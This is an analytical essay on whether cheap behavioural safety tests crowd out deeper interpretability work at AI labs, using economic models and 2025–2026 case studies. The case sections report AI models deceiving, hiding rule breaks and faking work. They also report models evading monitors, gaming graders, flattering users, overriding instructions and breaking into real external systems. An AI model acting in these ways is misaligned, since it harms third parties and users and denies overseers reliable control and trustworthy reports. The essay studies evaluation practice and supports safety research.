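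Anthropic had already committed to writing a report on the danger of sabotage for each frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard it would require if the model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. This meant that compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement about whether the model had crossed it. Assuming that a model has crossed the threshold can cost less than finding out. But the report still has to be supported by evidence. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 is that the model was unable to undermine the company's alignment assessment. If that claim is wrong, a faulty model could have passed the assessment almost as easily as a sound one, so the pass would be only weak evidence that the model is sound.

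## The crowding-out argument, premise by premise

Crowding out happens when a cheap check displaces a deep method that the lab would otherwise have used and that would have been worth its cost. Both conditions concern things that didn't happen, so nobody can detect crowding out just by looking at the tests a lab ran. For example, a lab that tests its model's behaviour for a week and skips a slow study of the model's internals may have let a cheap check crowd out a deep method, or it may have made a good decision.

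### The counterfactual test

To apply the definition, imagine the same lab with the same model, staff and deadline, but without the cheap check. Write $D = 1$ if the lab uses the deep method and $D = 0$ if it doesn't. Crowding out requires

$$D_{\text{with cheap check}} = 0, \qquad D_{\text{without cheap check}} = 1, \qquad V > C$$

where $C$ is the full cost of the deep method and $V$ is its expected value to everyone it affects. $V$ includes the value to people outside the lab, who would share the harm from a dangerous fault. It counts only what the deep method adds to the cheap check's result. If a quick test already tells the lab nearly everything a slow study would, skipping the slow study is simply a saving.

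A system card would probably also contain mostly behavioural results in cases where no crowding out had happened. Sometimes nobody would have used the deep method anyway. Without good behavioural tests, a lab might release its model on thinner evidence instead of spending two months studying the model's internals, and removing the tests would then only make things worse. A proof that a model is honest is an extreme case. Nobody can yet state the theorem, so no quick test can have displaced it. A lab may also drop a deep method because it didn't work, in which case $V < C$ and the lab was right.

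### The five premises

The argument that crowding out does happen runs as follows:

1. Deep attempts cost more than cheap checks and more often end without an answer.
2. The lab, team or researcher bears that cost, while much of the benefit goes to others.
3. A cheap pass satisfies most of the people who ask for evidence of safety.
4. Time, computing power and staff are limited, so cheap checks take what deep methods need.
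5. The deep methods would have been worth their cost.

The high costs and shared benefits of deep work could explain why labs do too little of it, even if quick tests didn't exist. The argument that quick tests are to blame holds only if they remove a lab's reason for going deeper (premise 3) or use up the resources it would need (premise 4), and either would be enough.

### Cost and the chance of an answer

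Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method for following a model's computation from input to output. Even on prompts of tens of words, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and people needed a few hours to understand its results. At three hours per prompt, tracing one short prompt from each of the 2,300 sessions in the Mythos Preview audit would take 6,900 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic called this kind of research one of its "highest-risk, highest-reward" investments.

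That estimate dates from March 2025, and AI systems now do much of the analysis. Suppose automation cut a 30-day attempt to 3 days and left its chance of success at 30%. Each answer would then take 10 days on average instead of 100. A lab could fit four attempts into a 14-day release window, and if the attempts were independent, there would be a 76% chance that at least one succeeded. This would remove most of the argument that deep methods take too long.

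So far, though, automation has probably sped up reading a model's internal activity more than explaining it. Anthropic's automated scores for evaluation awareness, for instance, didn't show how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour. It still looks safe to say that a full explanation costs more, though that may soon change. How often deep attempts fail is much harder to establish, partly because researchers often don't write up their failures.

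### Who pays and who benefits

Economists have a standard reason to expect too little research of this kind. *Position* (2025), which proposes that labs release small versions of their models for outside study, restates Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private actors invest less in ideas than society would prefer because other people can copy them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI safety research, which has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others. But the paper doesn't settle how much of the needed work is basic research, where spillovers are usually largest, and how much is incremental.

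*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related problem, in which several competing firms build products on one AI provider's system. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. After that, the firms can pay for extra safety training of their own and compete for customers. The provider has already spent its money when bargaining starts, and the firms keep part of what its safety work saves them, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

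Tsoy's model supports the general point about incentives, but it doesn't include a choice between cheap checks and deep methods. "Safety investment" in the model means collecting more training data, which predictably reduces accidents. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, where outsiders would bear more of the harm.

Labs sometimes give deep methods away. In May 2025, Anthropic released its circuit-tracing method as open-source software that works on popular open models (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic paid to develop the method, and its competitors can now use it for free. A company worried mainly about copying would have kept it secret, so Anthropic presumably benefits in other ways, such as a good reputation or easier hiring.

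A more serious objection is that cheap checks have spillovers too. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund the infrastructure for testing frontier AI as a public good, like other scientific measurement. If outsiders share the benefits of both cheap checks and deep methods, it isn't obvious why labs would underinvest more in the deep methods.

Weitzman's index shows one way this could happen. Return to the earlier example, in which a cheap answer was worth 10 and a deep one 200, and suppose that half the value of any answer goes to people outside the lab. The indices become

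$$z_{\text{cheap}} = 5 - \frac{1}{0.9} \approx 3.9, \qquad z_{\text{deep}} = 100 - \frac{30}{0.3} = 0$$

The deep method used to rank first, but now the lab gains nothing on average by trying it, while the cheap check is still clearly worth running. To break even, the lab needs to receive about 11% of the value of a cheap answer, but 50% of the value of a deep one. The same spillover can therefore rule out the deep method without ruling out the cheap check.

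This result depends on the deep method having the thinner margin. Its expected value was twice its cost, while the cheap check's was nine times. If a deep answer were worth 2,000, the lab would need to receive only 5% of that value to break even, and the deep method would still be worth funding at a level of spillover that made the cheap check not worth funding.

The halved example also isn't crowding out, because the cheap check doesn't cause the lab's underinvestment. The deep method's index would be zero with or without the check, so removing the check wouldn't bring the deep method back.

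### How researchers judge null results

An inconclusive project may also hurt the researcher who undertook it. A researcher who spends a year on a project and finds nothing may struggle to publish it, while a behavioural evaluation at least produces a score to report. The best evidence on this comes from academic research on null results (findings of no clear effect).

In *The Null Result Penalty* (2022), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues asked economists to judge short descriptions of invented studies. They invited 14,087 researchers at the top 200 institutions, and 480 completed the survey. Each participant read four descriptions. In one, researchers gave low-income students $8,000 and measured how many finished a bachelor's degree. Some participants read that the money raised the completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, and others that it raised the rate by 1.1. Both versions had the same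 sample size and standard error (2.9 points).

On average, participants thought the null versions were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a drop of about a quarter. They also rated those studies lower in quality and importance. The penalty was similar among PhD students and journal editors. It grew by another 6.3 points when the description included an expert forecast of a large effect, although such a forecast makes a null result more surprising. In a second experiment, 95 graduate students and early-career researchers rated the null results as much less precise, even though the reported precision was identical. At least part of the penalty therefore looks like a mistake in reasoning.

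These null results were informative. An estimate of 1.1 with a standard error of 2.9 is about 5.6 times as likely if the true effect is zero as if it is 6.6, so a reader should change their mind after seeing it. An inconclusive project wouldn't justify that. If economists penalise an informative null result, a manager may penalise an inconclusive project even more, and with better reason.

Reviewers may be kinder to nonsignificant results than researchers expect. Discover Magazine describes an experiment by Elson and colleagues (2020) in which conference reviewers gave an abstract with a significant result a score about one point higher, out of ten, than one without. Elson and colleagues thought the difference was too small to affect acceptance rates much. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?* cites earlier research that found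 journal editors were just as likely to accept nonsignificant results. It also reports an experiment by Louis Schiekiera and colleagues in which clinical psychologists judged that a nonsignificant result lowered an abstract's chances of submission, and of finding readers and citations.

The published record still leans heavily towards positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes how Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of the 71 Registered Reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) found strong selection for significant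 results across political science, though it was somewhat weaker for randomised experiments and pre-registered studies.

At least one subfield of machine learning has the same problem. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined research on using machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned only negative ones.

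The crowding-out argument depends more on the penalty researchers expect than on the one they would receive, because they choose a project before they know how it will turn out. But these experiments are only loosely comparable to AI labs, which pay researchers a salary and can reward a well-run project that failed. None of the experiments measured how managers at AI labs treat such projects.

### When a cheap pass is enough

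Customers, regulators and a lab's own leaders may all want evidence of safety before a release. If passing a cheap check satisfies them, the lab has one less reason to use a deeper method. In this case the cheap check itself changes the lab's decision, which meets the definition of crowding out.

The following example meets all three conditions for crowding out. Suppose a deep method costs 30 and has a 0.3 chance of producing an answer worth 200, of which the lab receives 120. Of that 120, 80 comes from fixing a fault before it does damage, and 40 comes from customers who won't buy without evidence of safety. If there is no cheap check, the lab expects to gain $0.3 \times 120 = 36$, so it uses the deep method. If customers will accept a quick test that the model has passed, the lab already has the 40, so the deep method would add only $0.3 \times 80 = 24$ and the lab drops it. For everyone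 together, a deep answer would still add 160, or $0.3 \times 160 = 48$ on average, which is more than the cost of 30.

Some of the people who ask for evidence are harder to satisfy. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but it couldn't delay the release, and Anthropic published the system card anyway. So the people who can delay a release mostly decide how much evidence is enough. At Anthropic and OpenAI, those people work for the company or sit on its board, and they also have to consider the drawbacks of a delay.

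### Long waits in cancer research

Drug companies face a similar choice, and the data on it are much better. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, asked whether companies avoid cancer research that takes a long time to produce results. To get a new cancer drug approved, a company usually has to show that patients live longer. If patients tend to survive for many years without the drug, the trial takes many years. A private company funded a 3-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that hadn't spread.

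Budish and colleagues matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. A 10-percentage-point increase in the five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread, about 6,000 were for cancers that hadn't, and only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

This pattern alone doesn't show that companies were making a mistake, since early-stage cancer might be harder to treat or demand for new drugs might be lower. So the economists looked at blood cancers, for which US regulators accept surrogate endpoints, quicker measurements that stand in for survival. Blood cell counts, for example, can show whether leukaemia has gone into remission before researchers know how long patients will live. Blood cancers with longer survival times did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers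 and other cancers had similar numbers of trials where survival was short and a surrogate saved little time, which makes it less likely that blood cancers attract more research in general.

Even that doesn't prove companies underinvest, since a planner acting in everyone's interest would also prefer quicker projects. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private trials. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Private companies seem to avoid long waits more than public funders do, although sponsor data were missing for about half the trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits.

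The lesson for AI labs is that a long wait can discourage private research even when the science is promising, though the reasons may differ. A drug company often files its patent years before it can sell the drug, so each year of trials uses up a year of protected sales. Labs face no comparable deadline on a safety finding. But a successful trial gives a drug company something to sell, while a successful safety study may give a lab a reason to delay its product. In that respect, a lab may have less incentive than a drug company to do slow research.

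Cheap checks don't necessarily crowd out deeper research. In blood cancers, the quick measurement was associated with more research, including on patients who live a long time, and it worked because blood counts track survival closely. Prostate-specific antigen, a substance measured in the blood, correlates with the extent of prostate cancer but doesn't drive the disease, so a drug that lowers it may not help anyone live longer. A lab could safely rely on a behavioural test that, like the blood count, is closely tied to the outcome that matters because it reliably catches dangerous faults. But a test with a low detection rate could satisfy everyone while giving them little information about the risk.

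### Effort moves to what a lab can measure

Cheap checks could also displace deep methods by taking up people's time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard theory of how this happens. It begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Such pay may encourage teachers to work harder on basic skills, but it may also draw their effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

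In their mathematical model, an employer can measure the results of task 1 but not those of task 2. The best reward for each unit of measured performance is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ measures how quickly one task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of the other. $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement.

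Suppose the measurement is perfect, so the denominator is 1, and let $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 2$. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, with $C_{12}/C_{22} = 0.5$, the best reward is $1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$, so the employer should offer no bonus for the measured task even though it measures that task perfectly. If each task makes the other easier, with $C_{12}/C_{22} = -0.5$, the best reward rises to 2.

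Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose work is worthless without some quality the customer can't measure, such as attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to neglect that quality completely, so a fixed fee is best. The same theory predicts that a lab that rewards staff for finished test reports will pull them away from studies whose progress nobody can measure.

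The theory fits labs less well if they pay staff fixed salaries. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker on a fixed wage is willing to divide a normal amount of effort however the employer asks. Something else, such as a release deadline or promotion criteria, would have to push lab staff towards quick tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A lab with a separate interpretability team already does roughly this.

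The two kinds of check may also complement each other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends using interpretability alongside behavioural tests and red-teaming. Anthropic's audits already combine both kinds. If a quick test makes a deep study easier to start, $C_{12}$ is negative and the prediction reverses.

Dropping a quick check also frees up little time or computing power. Four 3-day checks take 12 days, less than half of what a 30-day study needs. A large interpretability project probably competes for computing power mainly with the training of the next model, not with a few thousand test conversations.

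Competition for staff is more plausible, because the same alignment researchers may have to read test transcripts before every release. But Anthropic's figure for expert time on Mythos Preview doesn't separate time spent on cheap checks from time spent on deep methods, so we can't tell from it whether one took time from the other. The premise that cheap checks use up what deep methods need has the least support of the five. The argument can still hold without it, as long as passing the cheap checks is enough to satisfy the people who decide on a release.

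### Whether the deep methods were worth it

Behaviour alone sometimes can't show why a model did something. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found that the model was already representing "rabbit" before it started the second line, though they had expected it to choose words one at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they removed that part of its internal activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". A reader who saw only the poem couldn't tell whether the model had planned the rhyme. The same uncertainty is more serious when a model behaves well in a safety test.

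*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) gives another reason to study a model's internal activity. Testers usually begin with a human theory of how a model might be dangerous and build a scenario around it. To test for sandbagging, for example, they look for signs that a model is deliberately hiding its abilities. This approach may miss a danger that nobody has thought of. A method that found unfamiliar patterns in the model's internal activity could help researchers study such a danger before they had a name for it.

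Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) go further in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, arguing that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is optimising for. Even if that's true, a particular 30-day study may not be worth the time, because it might fail or examine something unrelated to the risk.

The same paper also contains some of the best evidence that labs are selecting methods sensibly. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge growing concern that much interpretability work has had little practical effect. They cite a benchmark in which better prompts or further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. A lab that chose simpler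 methods after seeing these results wouldn't be making an obvious mistake.

But controlling a model is a different task from finding a hidden fault in it. A lab can often change a model's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, without knowing why it behaved badly. Interpretability could therefore be worse than prompting at controlling models and still be valuable for finding hidden faults.

Orgad and colleagues offer a third explanation for the field's limited impact, which is that academics have had little reason to make deep methods useful. Researchers can publish an interpretability paper for its new technique without showing that anyone can use it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". If so, deep methods may be less useful than they could be, even without competition from cheap checks or any basic flaw in the methods. A lab would then be right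 to reject today's versions, and the remedy would mostly be to change how the field rewards research.

### Telling crowding out from sensible selection

The cancer study suggests a way to separate the explanations. Suppose a lab had twice as long to decide on a release, with the same tools and staff. If it still ignored deep methods, lack of time was probably not the obstacle. If it used them more, time did matter, but its earlier choice wasn't necessarily wrong. A sensible lab also does more slow research when it has more time. Comparing the lab with testers who have different incentives would help show whether the choice was wrong, as the comparison with public funders did in the cancer study.

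| Evidence | Would favour crowding out | Would favour sensible selection |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on models with known faults | Deep methods catch serious faults that all the quick checks miss | Deep methods catch the same faults or fewer |
| Publicly funded testers with the same access as the lab | They use deep methods more than the lab does, and find more | They choose a similar mix |
| Records of abandoned deep studies | Staff left promising work to prepare quick tests for a release | The tools failed, or the answer would have changed nothing |
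| A quick check that stops being accepted as evidence | The lab turns to a deep method | The lab turns to another behavioural method, or does without |

Each comparison has problems. Public testers rarely get the same access as a lab's own staff, and they may hire people who already prefer deep methods. A lab that kept records of abandoned projects would have to record the reason for dropping each one at the time, because a team may later blame a deadline for ending a study that wasn't producing results.

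The last row comes closest to testing the definition directly, and something like it has already happened. When Opus 4.6 was too capable for Anthropic's quick rule-out tests, the company turned to human trials, expert judgement and a staff survey. Most of that was slower or more expensive than the old tests, but none of it was a deep method, so the quick tests don't seem to have been crowding out interpretability or proof here. But these were questions about what the model could do, which people can often answer by watching it work. A quick test for deception that everyone had stopped trusting would be a better case, because a lab checking for deception can't take a model's good behaviour at face value.

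## What labs run before they deploy a model

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published several accounts of how specific tests led to decisions. In some, a quick test missed a serious problem, which is consistent with the crowding-out argument. In others, a quick test delayed or stopped a release, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that labs run cheap checks mainly because everyone is pleased when a model passes.

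### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could then connect an early version to coding tools that let it act without someone approving each step. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that in February 2026 Anthropic added a day of testing before allowing this, to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against the company from inside its systems.

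For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. People from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen light checks in parallel, including:

- a larger run of the automated behavioural audit
- the same audit on a version of the model steered to suppress its awareness of being tested
- tests of how well the model could evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities
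- measurements of how much the model could work out in one pass through the network, before writing anything that a monitor could read
- a replay of a week of real requests from staff to coding agents, with monitoring software checking the results
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys

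The steered audit used an interpretability tool and fitted into a single day, presumably because the researchers already had the tool and only needed to apply it to a new model. It made a behavioural test harder to game, but it didn't explain why the model behaved as it did.

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, but the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes made up steps it hadn't carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team combined these findings into a single recommendation to go ahead. Research leaders reviewed it, and Anthropic opened the model to internal use on 24 February.

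Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. A researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, and it also stopped every other user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In a few rare cases, an early version broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

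Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had caught none of the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. It gave several reasons. The AI investigator in the audit has difficulty simulating very long working sessions, where the worst incidents happened. A small test group can't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model. A 24-hour limit also encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures.

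Some of the behaviour was also too rare to find in a day. Anthropic's monitoring software found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If the rate were exactly one in a million, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case would require

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 3 \text{ million}$$

randomly chosen transcripts. The tests in Anthropic's full alignment assessment, which went on well beyond the first day, produced tens or hundreds of thousands. Scenarios designed to tempt the model should raise the rate, but nobody knows by how much.

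A deep method, such as a month-long study of the model's internals on ordinary prompts, might also have missed these incidents. They came to light because Anthropic watched the model's behaviour for longer and in more realistic settings. Interpretability researchers found internal signs of concealment in some of the episodes, but by then they already had the transcripts and knew where to look.

The review also doesn't meet the definition of crowding out, because it didn't replace anything slower. Under Anthropic's earlier practice, staff would have got the model a day sooner. The company says the review was still worth doing and that it will do the same for future models. It plans to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot and to run more of them inside the tools its staff use.

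### How much time testers get

Complaints about short testing periods go back at least to April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its new models, sometimes less than a week. Testers had six months with GPT‑4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* repeats the report's main claims, including one tester's view that the change was reckless. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety and used automated tools and tests on near-final models.

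That reply is partly right. Automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks, so the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. But automation doesn't shorten every study. Software couldn't have sped up cell growth in the eight-week laboratory trial with beginners in biology.

In July 2026, testers outside the labs were still complaining to Axios about short, capped access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said these problems arise because labs give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". They can't easily insist on two more months or on access to the model's internals.

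The time outside testers get still varies a lot. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. METR has more time to investigate a set of incidents involving Anthropic's models. Its agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs. METR can also interview staff, who have permission to share confidential information.

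| Who tested what | Time available |
|---|---|
| Testers of GPT‑4, 2023 | Six months |
| Testers of OpenAI's newer models, April 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week |
| Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | At most 13 days from first access to the published system card |
| Anthropic's staff on Mythos Preview, before internal use | 24 hours |
| SecureBio on GPT‑6.2 Astra, autumn 2026 | 18 days to the final report and 22 to the release |
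| METR on Anthropic's incidents | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |

Since GPT‑4, the longest period has been for an investigation after something had gone wrong, when no release depended on the answer. This fits the earlier point that a release deadline can rule out a slow method whatever its merits. But it doesn't show that labs would choose deep methods if they had more time. SecureBio had three weeks and used behavioural tests, which suited its questions.

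Testers also disagree about which deadline matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a smart misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. His argument gained support in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a lab needs some assurance before it can test a model safely, the first check has to be very fast, and slow studies would have to run later, alongside further training and testing.

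### The GPT‑4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks before release didn't stop the update.

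Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model by hand, checked it for safety problems and offered it to a small number of users. The automated results were generally good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The good results probably revealed little about the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for it, and the user trial measured things like thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used to help train the update. A model could do well in that trial by flattering users or by being more helpful, so a good result may have been about equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1), even though the trial produced a clear winner.

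In this case, passing the cheap checks was enough for the people who decided on the release, as the third premise of the crowding-out argument requires. But the evidence they gave less weight to came from people chatting with the model, which is also a behavioural check. OpenAI hadn't yet added its ongoing research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, to its release process. OpenAI doesn't say whether this was because of deadlines or because the research wasn't ready.

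OpenAI's remedies were mostly behavioural too. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try certain updates early and comment on them. It also said it would block a launch over qualitative concerns even when the metrics looked good. A deep method might have explained why the model became sycophantic, but OpenAI could have caught the problem with a simple test for sycophancy.

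### The search that missed a fourth incident

Anthropic had a similar experience in July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, so Anthropic checked whether anything comparable had happened with Claude. It used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity tests in which the model might have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each case the test's instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

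The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company says it chose the fast method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in the first search. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic therefore corrected the mistake with another cheap check that covered far more transcripts. The first search could have missed the fourth incident even if it had judged every transcript it read correctly.

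A slower study also changed Anthropic's view of why the first three incidents happened. In July the company had called them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been too willing to explain away evidence that the systems were real and to take harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

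The most informative part of the slower study was a behavioural experiment in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, edited the evidence in front of it, and watched whether its actions changed. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, mostly carried on when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. If Anthropic had relied on the models' stated reasons, it could easily have treated the two cases as the same problem.

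The researchers also examined the models' internals. For Mythos 5, this work "weakly suggested" that what the model said sometimes differed from, or was more confident than, its internal state. These findings usefully support the study's conclusion, which would probably have been similar without them. The study is therefore better evidence for investigating incidents longer than for using interpretability to do so.

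Monitoring the model's written reasoning also had a weakness. When Anthropic ran one type of monitor on the old transcripts, it caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, where the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as having no real stakes. A separate monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Once Anthropic understood the incidents, it could build a quick test for them. In one simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved badly in about 30% of cases. Nobody had written such a test before because nobody had thought of a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution. In this case slow work made a new cheap check possible, so the two were complements. (The lower rates are only moderately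 reassuring. The newer models misbehaved only after saying that the environment was simulated, and it was.)

### Releases that tests delayed or stopped

If labs used quick tests only to reassure people, bad results should rarely cost them anything. Several decisions in 2026 did cost them something.

The first came during the training of Mythos Preview. In February, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that hadn't mentioned one. It had apparently learned to please whatever was scoring its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company went back to a snapshot from before the habit appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

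Two months later, Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview after tests in which the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Observing the model's behavior was enough to establish the danger, and understanding how it found the flaws would have added little to the case for restricting it.

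OpenAI delayed GPT‑6 Astra on weaker evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's internal tests couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability. In response, OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

Astra was also delayed because OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, which it had taken a week to discover. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the breach and the extra safety work had delayed the model by some weeks. OpenAI released it on 3 September, after concluding that it met the critical threshold. By then OpenAI had added protections, including a system that monitors all outside use in which the model can operate tools. OpenAI says this monitoring uses a significant amount of computing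 power.

The strongest case is GPT‑6.1 Astra, a significant commercial product that OpenAI had planned to release in October but gave up because of how it behaved in tests. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. The model had been expected to be much better than GPT‑6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

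OpenAI's use of deception tests has also changed since the GPT‑4o update. In May 2025, it wrote that it had used them mostly to track progress and less to block a launch directly. Sixteen months later, deception was one of the reasons it cancelled a release.

But a passed test is harder to trust than a failed one is to act on, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra fifty days after shelving GPT‑6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the new model's system card. GPT‑6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

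His reading is pessimistic, and similar scores could also just mean similar behaviour. Behavioural scores alone can't easily show which explanation is right, because the model would pass under both. A method that could detect hidden deception would therefore be most valuable after a model has passed. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT‑6.1 shows that it will act when a model fails a quick check, but not whether it would run a slow one after a model passes the quick ones.

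SecureBio, an outside group, tested an early version of GPT‑6.2 with the outer layer of safety filters switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so the fix repaired a backup protection. The finding and the fix both came within a three-week release window.

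Labs now commonly restrict access to models with strong hacking abilities. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable cybersecurity configurations for approved users. Labs may also leave a model unreleased for reasons other than a failed safety test. Anthropic doesn't plan to release an internal model it calls "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests that the model might be too dangerous to release, or might just be specialised for internal work.

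### The August 2026 change of rating

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports that give an overall rating to each type of catastrophic risk across all its models. In the August 2026 report, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Webull, Anthropic said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the more cautious rating because it was less certain.

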